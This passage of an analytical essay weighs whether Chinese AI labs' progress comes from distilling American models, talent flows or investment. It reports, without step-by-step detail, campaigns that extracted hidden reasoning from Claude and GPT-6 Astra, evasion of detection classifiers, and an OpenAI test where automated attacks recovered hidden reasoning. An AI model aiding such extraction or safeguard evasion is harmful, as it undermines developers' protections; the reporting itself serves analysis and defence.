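Learning from so little text also takes little computation. By the rule of thumb for training computation, a model the size of GLM-5 would need about 4 × 10²¹ operations to go through 17 billion tokens once, or 0.06 per cent of what its pre-training took. That makes distillation attractive to a company short of chips, but the company still needs a good base model to start with, whether its own or someone else's.

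Lu (2025) writes in *On-Policy Distillation*, a post for the American company Thinking Machines, that a model learns language, broad reasoning and knowledge of the world in pre-training, while post-training "elicits targeted behavior". On this view, a teacher's answers mostly bring out abilities the base model already has in some form. Facts the base model never learned are harder to add, and Lu warns that training on new knowledge can damage behaviour the model learned earlier.

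The Chinese models' results fit this division fairly well. They are strongest at programming and tool use, which Anthropic says distillers targeted, and weaker on tests of knowledge. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that they fell further behind on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge. But a laboratory with fewer chips for pre-training that never distilled anything would probably show the same pattern. Programming is also the easiest subject for reinforcement learning, because a computer can check the results.

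### What a teacher can do for a student

The simplest way to use a teacher model's solution is to train the student model to imitate it. The student is trained to predict each token of the solution, so a 4,000-token solution provides 4,000 chances to correct the student. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail test, an attempt of the same length yields a single score. The student therefore learns much faster by imitation, as long as the teacher's solutions contain something the student hasn't learned.

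Imitation can also make reinforcement learning possible on tasks that would otherwise be too hard. With methods such as DeepSeek's GRPO, a model learns only from differences in score within a group of attempts, so it learns nothing if every attempt fails. A model that solves a task once in 1,000 tries has a 1.6 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a group of 16. If imitation raises its success rate to 10 per cent, that chance rises to 81 per cent, and the laboratory gets about fifty times as many useful groups from the same chips.

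Raising the success rate further, from 10 to 20 per cent, helps much less, because it increases the share of useful groups only from 81 to 97 per cent. So a few good examples may provide most of the benefit, and a strong base model may not need any. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any, although its base model was presumably trained on some text from the web that American models had written.

A teacher can also grade the student's attempts. If a student solves a task in one attempt out of ten, and the grader accepts every correct solution but also 10 per cent of the wrong ones, only 53 per cent of the accepted solutions are correct. Training then reinforces almost as many wrong solutions as correct ones. If the grader accepts just 2 per cent of the wrong solutions, that share rises to 85 per cent. A strong grader is therefore valuable even if the student is never trained on the grader's own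 solutions. It matters most for work such as reports and designs, where no automatic test exists.

An unauthorised distiller probably can't use on-policy distillation, an especially efficient method in which the student model writes its own attempt and the teacher model scores every token. The student gets detailed corrections of its own mistakes instead of examples of another model's work. The method requires the probability the teacher would have given each token, which a customer who receives only text can't calculate. A laboratory can get those probabilities from its own larger model or from any open-weight model.

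### What experiments have measured

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes an internal experiment on how much a student model improves when it is trained on a teacher model's hidden reasoning. The researchers started every run from the same pre-trained student. In the baseline runs, they trained it on the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that an ordinary customer can see. In the other runs, they added the teacher's exact reasoning. The training tasks came from programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

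After the first round of imitation, the students trained on the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests than those trained on summaries. The researchers then trained both kinds of student further with reinforcement learning. OKDIARIO reports that after this, the exact reasoning helped only when the student could use the largest amount of computation tested, and that the students trained on summaries did better when there was less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the result slightly more favourably, saying that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets", meaning when the model may do more computing for each answer.

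One possible reason is that the exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which only helps if it has room to finish. The head start from the hidden reasoning also shrank once the students practised for themselves. OpenAI still concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. It has an interest in that conclusion because it was announcing new protections at the same time, but it also reported the unfavourable result at smaller budgets, which makes the experiment more believable.

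Both groups of students were distilling, so the comparison measures only how much the hidden reasoning helps beyond what an ordinary customer can see. To measure the total gain from distillation, researchers would have to give one base model the same reinforcement learning with and without a teacher's help, and compare the results at several amounts of teacher data.

Anthropic goes further, saying its own research found that distillation can deliver "significant uplift" in programming, tool use and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. It also says the gains can spread, so a student model may acquire dangerous biological or cyber skills from exchanges that contain little about either subject. This is plausible, since better reasoning helps with almost everything. But Anthropic's report gives no figures for the uplift, which could be a few points on a test or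 several months of progress.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 doesn't clearly separate the two explanations, even though Zhipu says that the only change from GLM-5.2 was more post-training. If that is true, the improvement can't have come from a better architecture, a new pre-trained base or newly stolen weights. But it could still have come from a teacher model, which is most useful during post-training. Zhipu describes "more environments, more diverse tasks" but doesn't say who or what wrote them.

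Lambert argues in Interconnects that a laboratory cannot simply distil reinforcement-learning environments, the infrastructure to run them at scale, or the algorithms that combine them. He is clearly right about the infrastructure, because a laboratory can't get it from Claude's answers.

Lambert is less clearly right about the environments. Anthropic says that Zhipu used Claude to write tasks, provide solutions and implement the tests, which is a large part of making an environment. Alibaba allegedly used Claude to help develop its environments, and Xiaomi allegedly used it to reconstruct software developers' working environments from recorded conversations. Zhipu also allegedly used Claude to judge its models' outputs and to score and filter training data. Using Claude for programming and grading goes beyond the usual meaning of distillation, so Lambert's objection doesn't cover much of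 what Anthropic alleges.

Anthropic's account leaves open how much worse Zhipu would have done with another model. GLM-5.2 was itself good at programming, and Zhipu could have used it, or a rival's open-weight model, to write tasks and tests. Claude's contribution is only how much better it did this work than the next best substitute would have. That difference is probably larger for grading hard problems than for writing easy ones. Anthropic says that Zhipu "likely" used the outputs throughout its training pipeline, so even the extent of the use is partly inferred.

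The timing fits Anthropic's account. Over ten days in June, Zhipu ran 770,609 exchanges through the system it used to clean up reasoning extracted from Claude. GLM-5.2 came out on 22 June and GLM-5.3 in August, so the cleaned material could have been used to train GLM-5.3.

The closest match between a laboratory's alleged distillation and its model's abilities is in cybersecurity. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers turned public databases of software vulnerabilities into practice challenges, had another American company's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. CNN Chile reports that CAISSI, an American government testing centre, later judged GLM-5.3 to have the greatest cyber capability of any open-weight model released so far.

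That is suggestive, but Zhipu could also have used such challenges for ordinary reinforcement learning, since a program can check whether a model has found the hidden answer. GLM-5.3 was also a leading open-weight programming model, and programming skill carries over to finding vulnerabilities. Comparing GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on skills that Zhipu did and did not target would be more informative. If the targeted skills had improved much more than untargeted skills with equally good automatic tests, the teacher's answers would be the likelier cause.

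The two sides' factual claims are mostly compatible. Zhipu probably scaled up its own reinforcement learning, and Claude may well have written or graded some of the tasks. Lambert thinks Zhipu is very good at what it does, which would explain how it turned those tasks into a better model, but he hasn't shown that it would have had equally good tasks without American help.

### Environments for sale

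Chinese laboratories may be getting some of that help by buying from American data companies many of the environments that American developers use. Lambert writes in Interconnects that this market is growing quickly. He bases this on several sources and rumours, and admits to "large error bars" on both the size of the market and its effect.

A purchased training environment gives a model exercises and scores its attempts, without supplying a teacher model's answers. The model has to find the solutions itself, so the buyer needs a base model good enough to succeed sometimes and enough chips for many attempts. Chinese and American models trained on the same exercises would tend to become good at the same things, and outsiders could easily mistake that resemblance for a sign of distillation.

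Such purchases also weaken the argument based on Lambert's claim that environments can't be distilled. If Zhipu bought many of its environments, its rapid improvement would show that it could use them well, but not that it could design them. If several laboratories bought from the same suppliers, their success would have a shared cause, even though none had taken anything improperly. A laboratory that releases its models within days of finishing them could reach the market before American developers that bought the same material.

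### More exchanges, no better model

Going by Anthropic's September counts, the laboratories that distilled more did not consistently have better models. One might expect them to if distillation were the main source of capability. Alibaba had 151 million exchanges, 44 times Zhipu's 3.4 million, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored at least as well as any of Alibaba's open-weight models on the autumn index. In July, Zhipu but not Alibaba was within ten points of the leader. Moonshot had the second-largest count and the best Chinese model.

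This is weak evidence against distillation, partly because the counts cover different lengths of time. Zhipu's covers 17 days and Alibaba's about three months, so Alibaba's count is 44 times as large in total but only about 8 times as large per day. The counts also include only the exchanges that Anthropic both noticed and traced to the right company. A laboratory that hid its traffic well, or mainly used OpenAI's or Google's models, would have a small count however much it distilled.

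Much of Alibaba's traffic also came too late to have contributed to the models in the comparison. Qwen 4, released in the autumn, would be a better test. Tom's Hardware says it seems to be slightly less popular with users, but popularity is not a direct measure of capability, and Alibaba offers the model only through its own service.

Exchanges also vary in value, and one carefully chosen, hard problem with a complete solution may teach a model more than a thousand routine requests. Anthropic says that Alibaba's system added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, which suggests mass collection. Alibaba is a far larger company with many more models to train, and its staff also used Claude for research and internal software. If a moderate number of examples provides most of the benefit, as the calculation for reinforcement learning suggests, a laboratory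 with 3.4 million exchanges might gain nearly as much as one with 151 million.

A laboratory that has fallen behind also has more reason to copy, which may make copying look less useful than it is, just as a useful drug can look harmful in a simple comparison because doctors give more of it to sicker patients. With only four companies in the comparison, even a perfect match between the order of the counts and the order of the scores would happen by chance one time in 24.

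### After the defences of October 2026

A better test would be to cut off the labs' access to the model they distil from and see how their own models then develop. Something like this began in the autumn. In October, Anthropic said that new defences had cut the data distillers collected from Claude by about 90 to 99 per cent. According to CNN Chile, it had introduced a classifier that detects attempts to extract reasoning, stopped new accounts from editing the earlier context of a conversation, and set tighter limits for persistent offenders. Since 24 September it had also charged for some blocked requests. It banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began.

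Anthropic can only measure the extraction it detects, so its statistics omit any distiller who gets past the classifier. The company said it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to evade its defences, and expected that it and the distillers would keep adapting to each other indefinitely. Still, the defences probably had a substantial effect, since Anthropic says it lost significant revenue and trillions of tokens of distillers' paid traffic because of them. That token total presumably includes the distillers' inputs as well as Claude's replies.

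The laboratories apparently found another model to distil. At the end of October, The Information reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*. The models were Kimi K3.1 Pro and a 17 October update of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. IBTimes UK adds that sources in the reporting said Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the laboratories towards OpenAI because its defences were looser.

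The sources are anonymous, but OpenAI's tests support what they say about its defences. OpenAI reports that automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards recovered the hidden reasoning from an earlier request in 54 per cent of attempts, compared with 0.2 per cent with the new safeguards in GPT-6.2 Astra.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the autumn index, 11 points below Astra, the model it had allegedly learned from. If The Information is right, this also suggests a limit to distillation, because heavy use of Astra's answers did not make Kimi its equal. Moonshot may not have had time to make full use of those answers, however, since Astra had been available for less than two months.

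OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and, according to OKDIARIO, was adding some of the new protections to the older Astra as well. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person familiar with the matter who says that Moonshot has since switched again and begun distilling Google's and Meta's models, because data from Anthropic and OpenAI have become so hard to get. A company that goes to this much trouble must think the models' answers are useful, though their main use could be to save time and money.

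There are some signs of a slowdown. According to the same report, Zhipu is behind schedule on its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. One person attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, and another said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. This fits the shared-extraction hypothesis, which predicts that laboratories will struggle at the same time if they lose the same source.

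But GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.3, and a first training run of that size could easily be late for other reasons. Zhipu did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November. It has 750 billion parameters, the same as GLM-5.3, and Zhipu says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If independent tests confirm this, Zhipu will have made a large improvement while answers from American models were scarce.

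Chip policy makes the results harder to interpret. On 19 November, two days after OpenAI released its better-protected models, an American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres took effect. Operators already providing such computing have 90 days to obtain licences, so the laboratories may not have lost much computing power yet. But if they slow down in 2027, the cause could be the chip rule, the better safeguards or both. The Business Times reports that Moonshot, which prefers to rent chips abroad, expects the usual gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses that access entirely.

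The index scores are also inconclusive. In late November, Tom's Hardware put the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. The gap had grown from 13 points to 18 in about a month, but K3.1 Pro's score had hardly changed, so the increase came almost entirely from a new American model. It was also too early for the loss of data to show up in a new Moonshot flagship.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Chinese models are three to six months behind the frontier and could fall nine months behind if the crackdown on distillation slows them further. This is a journalist's rough estimate, but if it is right, distillation has shortened the lag by roughly three to six months, and the best Chinese laboratories would still be within a year of the frontier without it.

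DeepSeek's next models should be more informative than Moonshot's, because DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips and depends less on foreign data centres. If DeepSeek slows down as much as Moonshot does, the loss of American models' answers is a likelier cause than the chip rule, although the change of chips could also cause delays. If only Moonshot slows down, the chip rule is the better explanation. Keeping pace wouldn't prove that a laboratory never needed American answers, since it can still train on those it has saved. But saved answers will become less useful with each new generation of American models, so continued progress through 2027 would be much stronger evidence of a laboratory's own ability than a good release this winter.

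## Universities, staff and investors the laboratories have in common

As American models' answers become harder to get, the laboratories have to rely more on their own engineers. Many of them trained in the same few places, and some have worked for two or three of the laboratories. Most of the laboratories also share investors. These links make the five successes less independent of one another, but most of the links are within China, so they bear on the four explanations differently than a shared American source would.

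### Where the founders came from

Zhipu and Moonshot both have roots in Tsinghua University's Knowledge Engineering Group. Zhipu's founders, the professors Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, came from the group. So did Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, who then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Tech Buzz China's *Lab directory*. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, considers Tsinghua's large pool of eager students central to Zhipu's success.

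The founders and leaders of the other laboratories have different backgrounds. Liang Wenfeng studied at Zhejiang University and ran the hedge fund High-Flyer before he set up DeepSeek. *Forget the Leaderboard* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) found no time at a Western laboratory in his career, which it calls rare among founders of top laboratories. MiniMax's founders, Yan Junjie and Yun Yeyi, had both worked at the image-recognition company SenseTime. Qwen developed inside Alibaba. Lin Junyang, its technical leader until March 2026, studied at Peking University, and Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, once worked for Microsoft.

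Judging by who founded them, the five laboratories therefore have about four separate origins. But many of the industry's leaders once worked for the same company, Microsoft. *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by WireScreen, which traces Chinese share ownership, started from a journalists' list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI. Sixteen of them had worked at Microsoft, most at Microsoft Research Asia, which opened in Beijing in 1998. The sixteen include Zhou and the heads of StepFun, 01.AI and SenseTime.

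It is hard to say whether Microsoft Research Asia counts as a foreign source of capability, because an American company paid for it, but it is in Beijing and most of its researchers are Chinese. A connection to it also did not guarantee success, since 01.AI had one and has given up frontier models.

### The study of DeepSeek's authors

Outsiders have studied DeepSeek's staff more closely than those of the other laboratories. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 names on the company's first five papers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic publications. Its author profiles list the institutions named on each person's papers, which shows roughly where the person was each year. They found profiles for 211 people, and institutions for 201 of them.

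In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same two researchers, which added DeepSeek's papers on V3.2 and V4.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At an American institution at some time | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

In the first study, 31 of the 49 researchers with American experience had spent only one year in the United States, and nine had spent five or more. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now produce researchers of this quality without foreign help. They also point out that the researchers with American experience are the most cited in the group.

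But some of the data look wrong. The American institutions in the first study include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Pfizer and a maker of fuel cells. The study lists Dejian Yang, a core contributor to R1, at the British branch of Pharmaron, which does research for drug companies. It also lists Liang as having moved back and forth between China and the United States, which contradicts Tech Buzz China's account of his career.

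The most likely cause is mistaken identity. Many Chinese researchers share a name, especially when it is written in Latin letters, and OpenAlex sometimes merges two people into one profile. *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, 2026), on the catalogue's user forum, describes a case in which OpenAlex had apparently combined one paper's author with a biomedical researcher. Such errors could also explain some of the one-year stays in America, because a single misattributed paper is enough to create one.

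Merged profiles mostly add foreign institutions to the records of people who never left China, so the true share of purely domestic careers may be higher than 54 per cent. It may also be lower, because someone who took a master's degree abroad but published nothing there would look like a purely domestic researcher. The 2026 update also includes 85 authors without known institutions. The domestic share of all authors would be 41 per cent if all 85 had been abroad and 65 per cent if none had. About half is a fair summary, and only very large errors would overturn the finding that DeepSeek depends mainly on people trained in China.

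The first study is mild evidence against the idea that returning staff brought DeepSeek secrets from American laboratories. American universities teach published science, which anyone can read. An employee who had worked on GPT-4 would be a more plausible carrier of secrets, but the study's list of American institutions includes neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, and Google appears only once, as one author's current employer. The evidence is only mild because OpenAlex identifies researchers through their publications, and the big American laboratories publish little.

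The study also cannot settle the dispute over distillation, because an engineer who has never left China can still train a model on Claude's answers. Zegart and Johnston go beyond their evidence when they describe the time abroad as a "strategic national investment" by China. Affiliations show where people went, but not whether a government planned it, and the two researchers themselves say that intentions are hard to infer from such data.

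### Counts for the other laboratories

Tech Buzz China's atlas covers more laboratories in less depth. It tracks ten active laboratories, plus Baichuan and 01.AI, which have stopped competing in general models. Tsinghua has 27 links to the researchers in the atlas, more than the next three universities combined. Microsoft Research Asia has at least 11, more than any other Western-owned laboratory, according to Tech Buzz China's *Key takeaways*.

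About 63 per cent of the researchers in the atlas have a Chinese university in their record. The other 37 per cent did not necessarily study abroad, since some records may be incomplete. The samples are small, with nine people for DeepSeek and five each for Zhipu and Moonshot. Tech Buzz China itself describes the atlas as an unfinished product that relies on public CVs of uneven quality. The atlas is good enough to show that Tsinghua is the biggest single source of the industry's leaders, but not to compare one laboratory's staff with another's.

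The atlas says that all of DeepSeek's core researchers studied in China, whereas the first Hoover study found that half of the core team had spent time abroad (14 of the 28 people who appeared on all five papers and had known institutions). Both can be true, because someone educated in China may work abroad for a year. Mistaken identities probably account for part of the difference too, since the study counts Liang among the 14.

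### Engineers who changed employer

Luo Fuli has worked for three of the developers. She was at Alibaba before she joined DeepSeek, where she was one of 31 people named on all five of the early papers. In November 2025 she announced that she had joined Xiaomi, where she now leads work on the MiMo models.

Xiaomi's models changed greatly around that time. In the summer of 2025, Interconnects described them as small but capable, and said it was unclear whether the company was serious about competing. By June 2026 Xiaomi was close to the leaders. But MiMo-V2.6 Pro does not use DeepSeek's latent attention, which Xiaomi could have taken from DeepSeek's papers without hiring anyone. If Luo brought something valuable with her, it was more likely judgement about how to run a large project, such as which experiments to skip. That judgement isn't visible in a model's architecture, so outsiders can't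 easily separate her contribution from the effect of Xiaomi's money.

Alibaba has both lost and gained staff. Lin Junyang stepped down as Qwen's technical leader in March 2026, according to news reports cited by LLM People, an unofficial directory of researchers. The directory also lists Tianyu Liu, who moved from Qwen to Moonshot and works there on programming and agents. In the other direction, Alibaba took over the teams that had built 01.AI's models and computing systems.

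Qwen remained competitive after Lin left, with Qwen3.7 Max close to the leader in early June and Qwen3.8 following in July. Alibaba had probably begun both models while he was still there, so Qwen 4 will be a better test of how much his departure affected the team. Moonshot could have learned about the Alibaba-style gate in Kimi K3's attention from Alibaba's paper, so the gate is not necessarily a result of hiring from Qwen.

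Tech Buzz China reports that former DeepSeek staff lead work at ByteDance's Seed laboratory. But DeepSeek has also built on ByteDance's published work. Because the laboratories publish so much, a similarity between two of their models is weak evidence that an engineer brought the idea from one company to the other.

Author lists are a poor guide to who still works at a laboratory. The Hoover update reports that 31 people appear on all seven DeepSeek papers, the same number as appeared on all of the first five. Anyone on all seven must have been on the first five, so unless the counting rules changed, these are the same 31 people. That group would include Luo, who was at Xiaomi by the time the V4 paper came out. DeepSeek therefore seems to keep naming people who have left, so studies based on its papers will miss some turnover.

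Some engineers have also come from American companies. The atlas counts at least five senior researchers who returned to China in 2025 and 2026 from places such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Two of the best known are Wu Yonghui, who left Google for ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent. Neither joined one of the five laboratories, and both returned after DeepSeek published V3. Their return may have helped Chinese developers keep up since then, but it came too late to explain how DeepSeek first got close.

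### Shared investors

Tencent has invested in DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun, even though it develops competing models. WireScreen found that Alibaba owns part of three of these companies and that HongShan, formerly the Chinese arm of the American investment firm Sequoia Capital, owns part of four. The table covers the four laboratories other than Alibaba's own.

| Laboratory | Tencent | Alibaba | HongShan | Who controls the company |
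|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Yes | Yes | Yes | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% |
| Moonshot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yang Zhilin, with 51.8% of the Beijing company |
| MiniMax | Yes | 12.6% | Yes | The founders, whose shares carry extra votes |
| DeepSeek | Since June 2026, reportedly | No | No | Liang Wenfeng, with 81.6% of the Hangzhou company |

Reports of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot range from the mid-teens to 36 per cent, and WireScreen gives no figure because it found no company confirmation. Xiaomi has also invested in rivals. It has backed MiniMax, according to Tiger Brokers' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*, and Caproasia lists it among Zhipu's investors.

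These stakes don't give the investors much power. Before MiniMax listed its shares, Alibaba owned 13.66 per cent of the company but had only 3.64 per cent of the votes. Tencent and the other commercial investors in DeepSeek reportedly got no votes and agreed not to sell for five years.

Sharing investors has not stopped the companies from competing either. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* noted that Alibaba announced an early version of Qwen3.8 three days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. When DeepSeek previewed V4 on 24 April 2026, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell by about 9 per cent within hours, so stock-market investors evidently saw the three as rivals. China Policy's *VCs form consortia to hedge risks in AI investments* explains the overlap more simply, saying that investors buy into the same start-ups together to spread their risk.

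Eighteen government bodies indirectly hold a combined 18.1 per cent of Moonshot's Beijing company. None of the company's thirteen direct shareholders is a government body, but WireScreen found these stakes by tracing the funds among them back to their own investors. The national pension fund has the largest, at 7.4 per cent. State bodies own 4.9 per cent of Zhipu, and Tsinghua University owns another 3.5 per cent. The state owns only 0.28 per cent of DeepSeek, through a national AI fund, though this is reportedly the only outside stake that carries voting rights.

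Shared investors can help explain the laboratories' parallel rise, because their money pays for chips and salaries. They cannot explain DeepSeek's early success, since Liang funded the laboratory from his hedge fund and first took outside money in 2026, long after V3 and R1. He raised 50 billion yuan in that round and kept full voting control, according to a summary in ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). Money was also not enough by itself, because Alibaba and Tencent had both backed Baichuan, which has since turned to healthcare.

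Investors could matter more as suppliers of computing. Alibaba and Tencent both sell cloud services, and an analyst quoted by China Daily expected Moonshot to get more stable access to computing power through the involvement of China Mobile, a state-owned operator. If several laboratories rented chips from the same investor, a shortage at that investor would slow them all, as would the loss of a shared teacher model.

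### What a shared talent pool does to the argument

Unlike shared access to American models, a shared supply of engineers from Tsinghua and Peking University doesn't compete with broad capacity as an explanation for the laboratories' rise, because skilled engineers are a large part of that capacity. Zhipu and Moonshot drew on the same research group, but this doesn't weaken the case that China can train people to build these models.

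These shared origins weaken the argument from the number of laboratories. Members of one Tsinghua group built Zhipu, so it is less surprising that a former member built Moonshot, and Moonshot's success is weaker evidence about the rest of the country. DeepSeek is stronger evidence because its founder came from another university and another industry, and it had no outside investors during its rise. DeepSeek and MiniMax would be better cases for testing whether Chinese capacity extends beyond Tsinghua.

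The capacity may also depend on fewer people than the word "broad" suggests. Interconnects counted 177 contributors to Alibaba's Qwen3, and DeepSeek named 356 authors across seven papers. A few thousand people could staff every serious laboratory in China. That is enough to produce several near-frontier models at once, but with so few people, a few job changes can take much of one laboratory's knowledge to another.

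Job changes matter to the argument that theft would benefit only a few laboratories, because a laboratory with stolen secrets may not want to share them but can't keep its engineers from leaving. If somebody stole a training method in 2024 and the engineers who used it moved to three other companies over the next two years, four laboratories would have benefited from one theft, and the later employers might not know where the method came from. Five successful laboratories are therefore somewhat weaker evidence against theft than they would be if nobody changed jobs.

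The state's holdings, through a pension fund and city finance offices, are normal investments and not evidence that it passes stolen secrets to several companies. It is the only shareholder that might want to do so, but it would not need to own shares to do it.

### Telling skill from secrets

Timing would help distinguish these possibilities. If an unpublished method spreads through staff moves, it should appear first at one laboratory and then at those that hired from it, usually within months of each hire. Laboratories that hired nobody from there should lack the method or find a different solution. If the common factor is good university training, similar skills should appear at laboratories whether or not they have exchanged staff. One could test this by comparing Xiaomi's training methods before and after Luo's arrival with those of a company that spent as much but hired no one from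 DeepSeek.

How a laboratory performs after losing an engineer is also evidence of where its capability comes from. Her judgement leaves with her, so the laboratory should get worse at whatever she did best, at least for a while, though it can go on using written recipes and code. This difference is harder to see in large teams because colleagues learn from one another, but it should still show when several senior people leave the same small group.

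Proof that a method was foreign and secret would require details that an independent team would be very unlikely to reproduce, such as an arbitrary setting, a bug, or an internal name from an American company's code. If the same odd detail appeared at several Chinese laboratories in the order in which they hired from one another, that would be strong evidence that stolen material had spread. Lawsuits over departing staff could reveal such details, because an employer that accuses a former engineer of taking a secret has to tell the court what the secret is. But an employer that had stolen the secret itself would have good reason not to sue, so a lack of lawsuits would not rule out theft.

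## Why China has many such laboratories and Europe, Japan and South Korea few

An engineer in Paris, Tokyo or Seoul can read DeepSeek's papers and download its weights as easily as one in Beijing. American models are easier to reach from the first three cities, because the companies that make them sell access there but not in China. Advanced chips are also easier to buy there, because American export controls have restricted Chinese laboratories' supply since 2022, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes. Yet by the autumn of 2026 Europe, Japan and South Korea had perhaps two near-frontier developers between them, which suggests that published designs and American models are not enough to produce several.

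### Mistral

The strongest European developer is Mistral, in Paris. It was using the mixture-of-experts technique before DeepSeek became famous, and published one such model, Mixtral, in December 2023. Still, its Large 3, from December 2025, looks a lot like DeepSeek-V3. Large 3 has 675 billion parameters and uses 41 billion per token (Mistral, 2025), while V3 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion. According to NVIDIA, Large 3 has 128 experts per layer, about half as many as DeepSeek's R1, which shares V3's architecture. Mistral may have started from DeepSeek's design and chosen fewer, larger experts, but similar sizes don't prove it.

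Mistral had enough chips for a model of this size. The Decoder reported that Mistral trained Large 3 on about 3,000 Nvidia H200s, whereas DeepSeek had trained V3 a year earlier on 2,048 H800s, a weaker chip. Large 3's published results were similar to those of Qwen and DeepSeek models at the time, but Mistral then fell behind. Its Medium 3.5 scores only 5 on the current Artificial Analysis index.

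Large 4 was a big improvement. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters, 52 billion of them used per token, and Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that the company trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips. A preview came out on 6 October 2026 and the weights on 29 October. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives the finished model 26 points, compared with 32 for Zhipu's and DeepSeek's best models, 46 for Moonshot's and 59 for Google's. Mistral spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning between the preview and the release, which added one point to the overall score but cut the cost per task from $4.21 to $2.06.

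Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. It leads GLM-5.3 by only 41 per cent to 40 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by only 19.7 to 19.3 on FrontierCode 2.0. The comparison leaves out Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public. Under the index's weighting, Mistral's two results would give a coding score of about 28, but Raschka calculates only 19 from Artificial Analysis' measurements. The difference may come from the test settings. Blind comparisons support Mistral's claim better. Graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's on 64 per cent of the prompts, but to Claude Opus 5.5's on only 22 per cent.

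Mistral therefore trails Zhipu and DeepSeek on the broad index but may be level with Alibaba and MiniMax, whose open-weight models score 32 or less. By a generous threshold, Europe has one near-frontier developer, and it had none before October.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea has several serious developers, partly because its government set out to create them. The Independent AI Foundation Model project, announced in June 2025, is a contest in which the government gives companies chips, data and money, judges their models about every six months and eliminates the weakest. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that fifteen groups applied and five won places: Naver, LG, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The programme's total budget is about $350 million. In the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000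 Nvidia H100 chips and spent about $45 million on data, much of which all the contestants shared.

The first round ended in January 2026 with a dispute over Chinese components. NC AI came last and dropped out, and the government also disqualified Naver because its model used vision and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen. These are separate networks that convert images and sound into a form the language model can process. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. Kan and colleagues think the original rules were unclear. The government decided only after the companies had submitted their models that contestants could use foreign architectures but had to train every component themselves from scratch.

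That rule usefully distinguishes borrowing a design from borrowing trained weights. SK Telecom's A.X K2 uses DeepSeek's indexer, which the rule allows because SK Telecom trained its own weights for it. Naver had used weights that Alibaba had already trained, so it borrowed the results of Alibaba's training as well as its design.

The government then added a fourth contestant, Motif Technologies, which had split off from the AI software company Moreh in February 2025. Motif has fewer than 30 employees and has raised only $17 million. It had the best score in the second round by a wide margin. Edaily reports these results from 13 August, on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index:

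| Company | Model | Parameters | Score (version 4.1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | 314 billion | 47 |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 37 |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | About 690 billion | 35 |
| LG | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 31 |

Upstage also has a model whose weights it keeps private. Artificial Analysis' *Korean AI lab Upstage has released Solar Pro 4* (2026) gave it 42 points, up from 14 for its predecessor in April. These scores can't be compared with Mistral's 26, because the October revision made the index much harder, but they can be compared with Chinese scores from the same week. Willison (2026) noted that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both had 53. Motif was six points behind these models, which anyone could download, and sixteen behind the Anthropic model at 63 that Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026) used for comparison.

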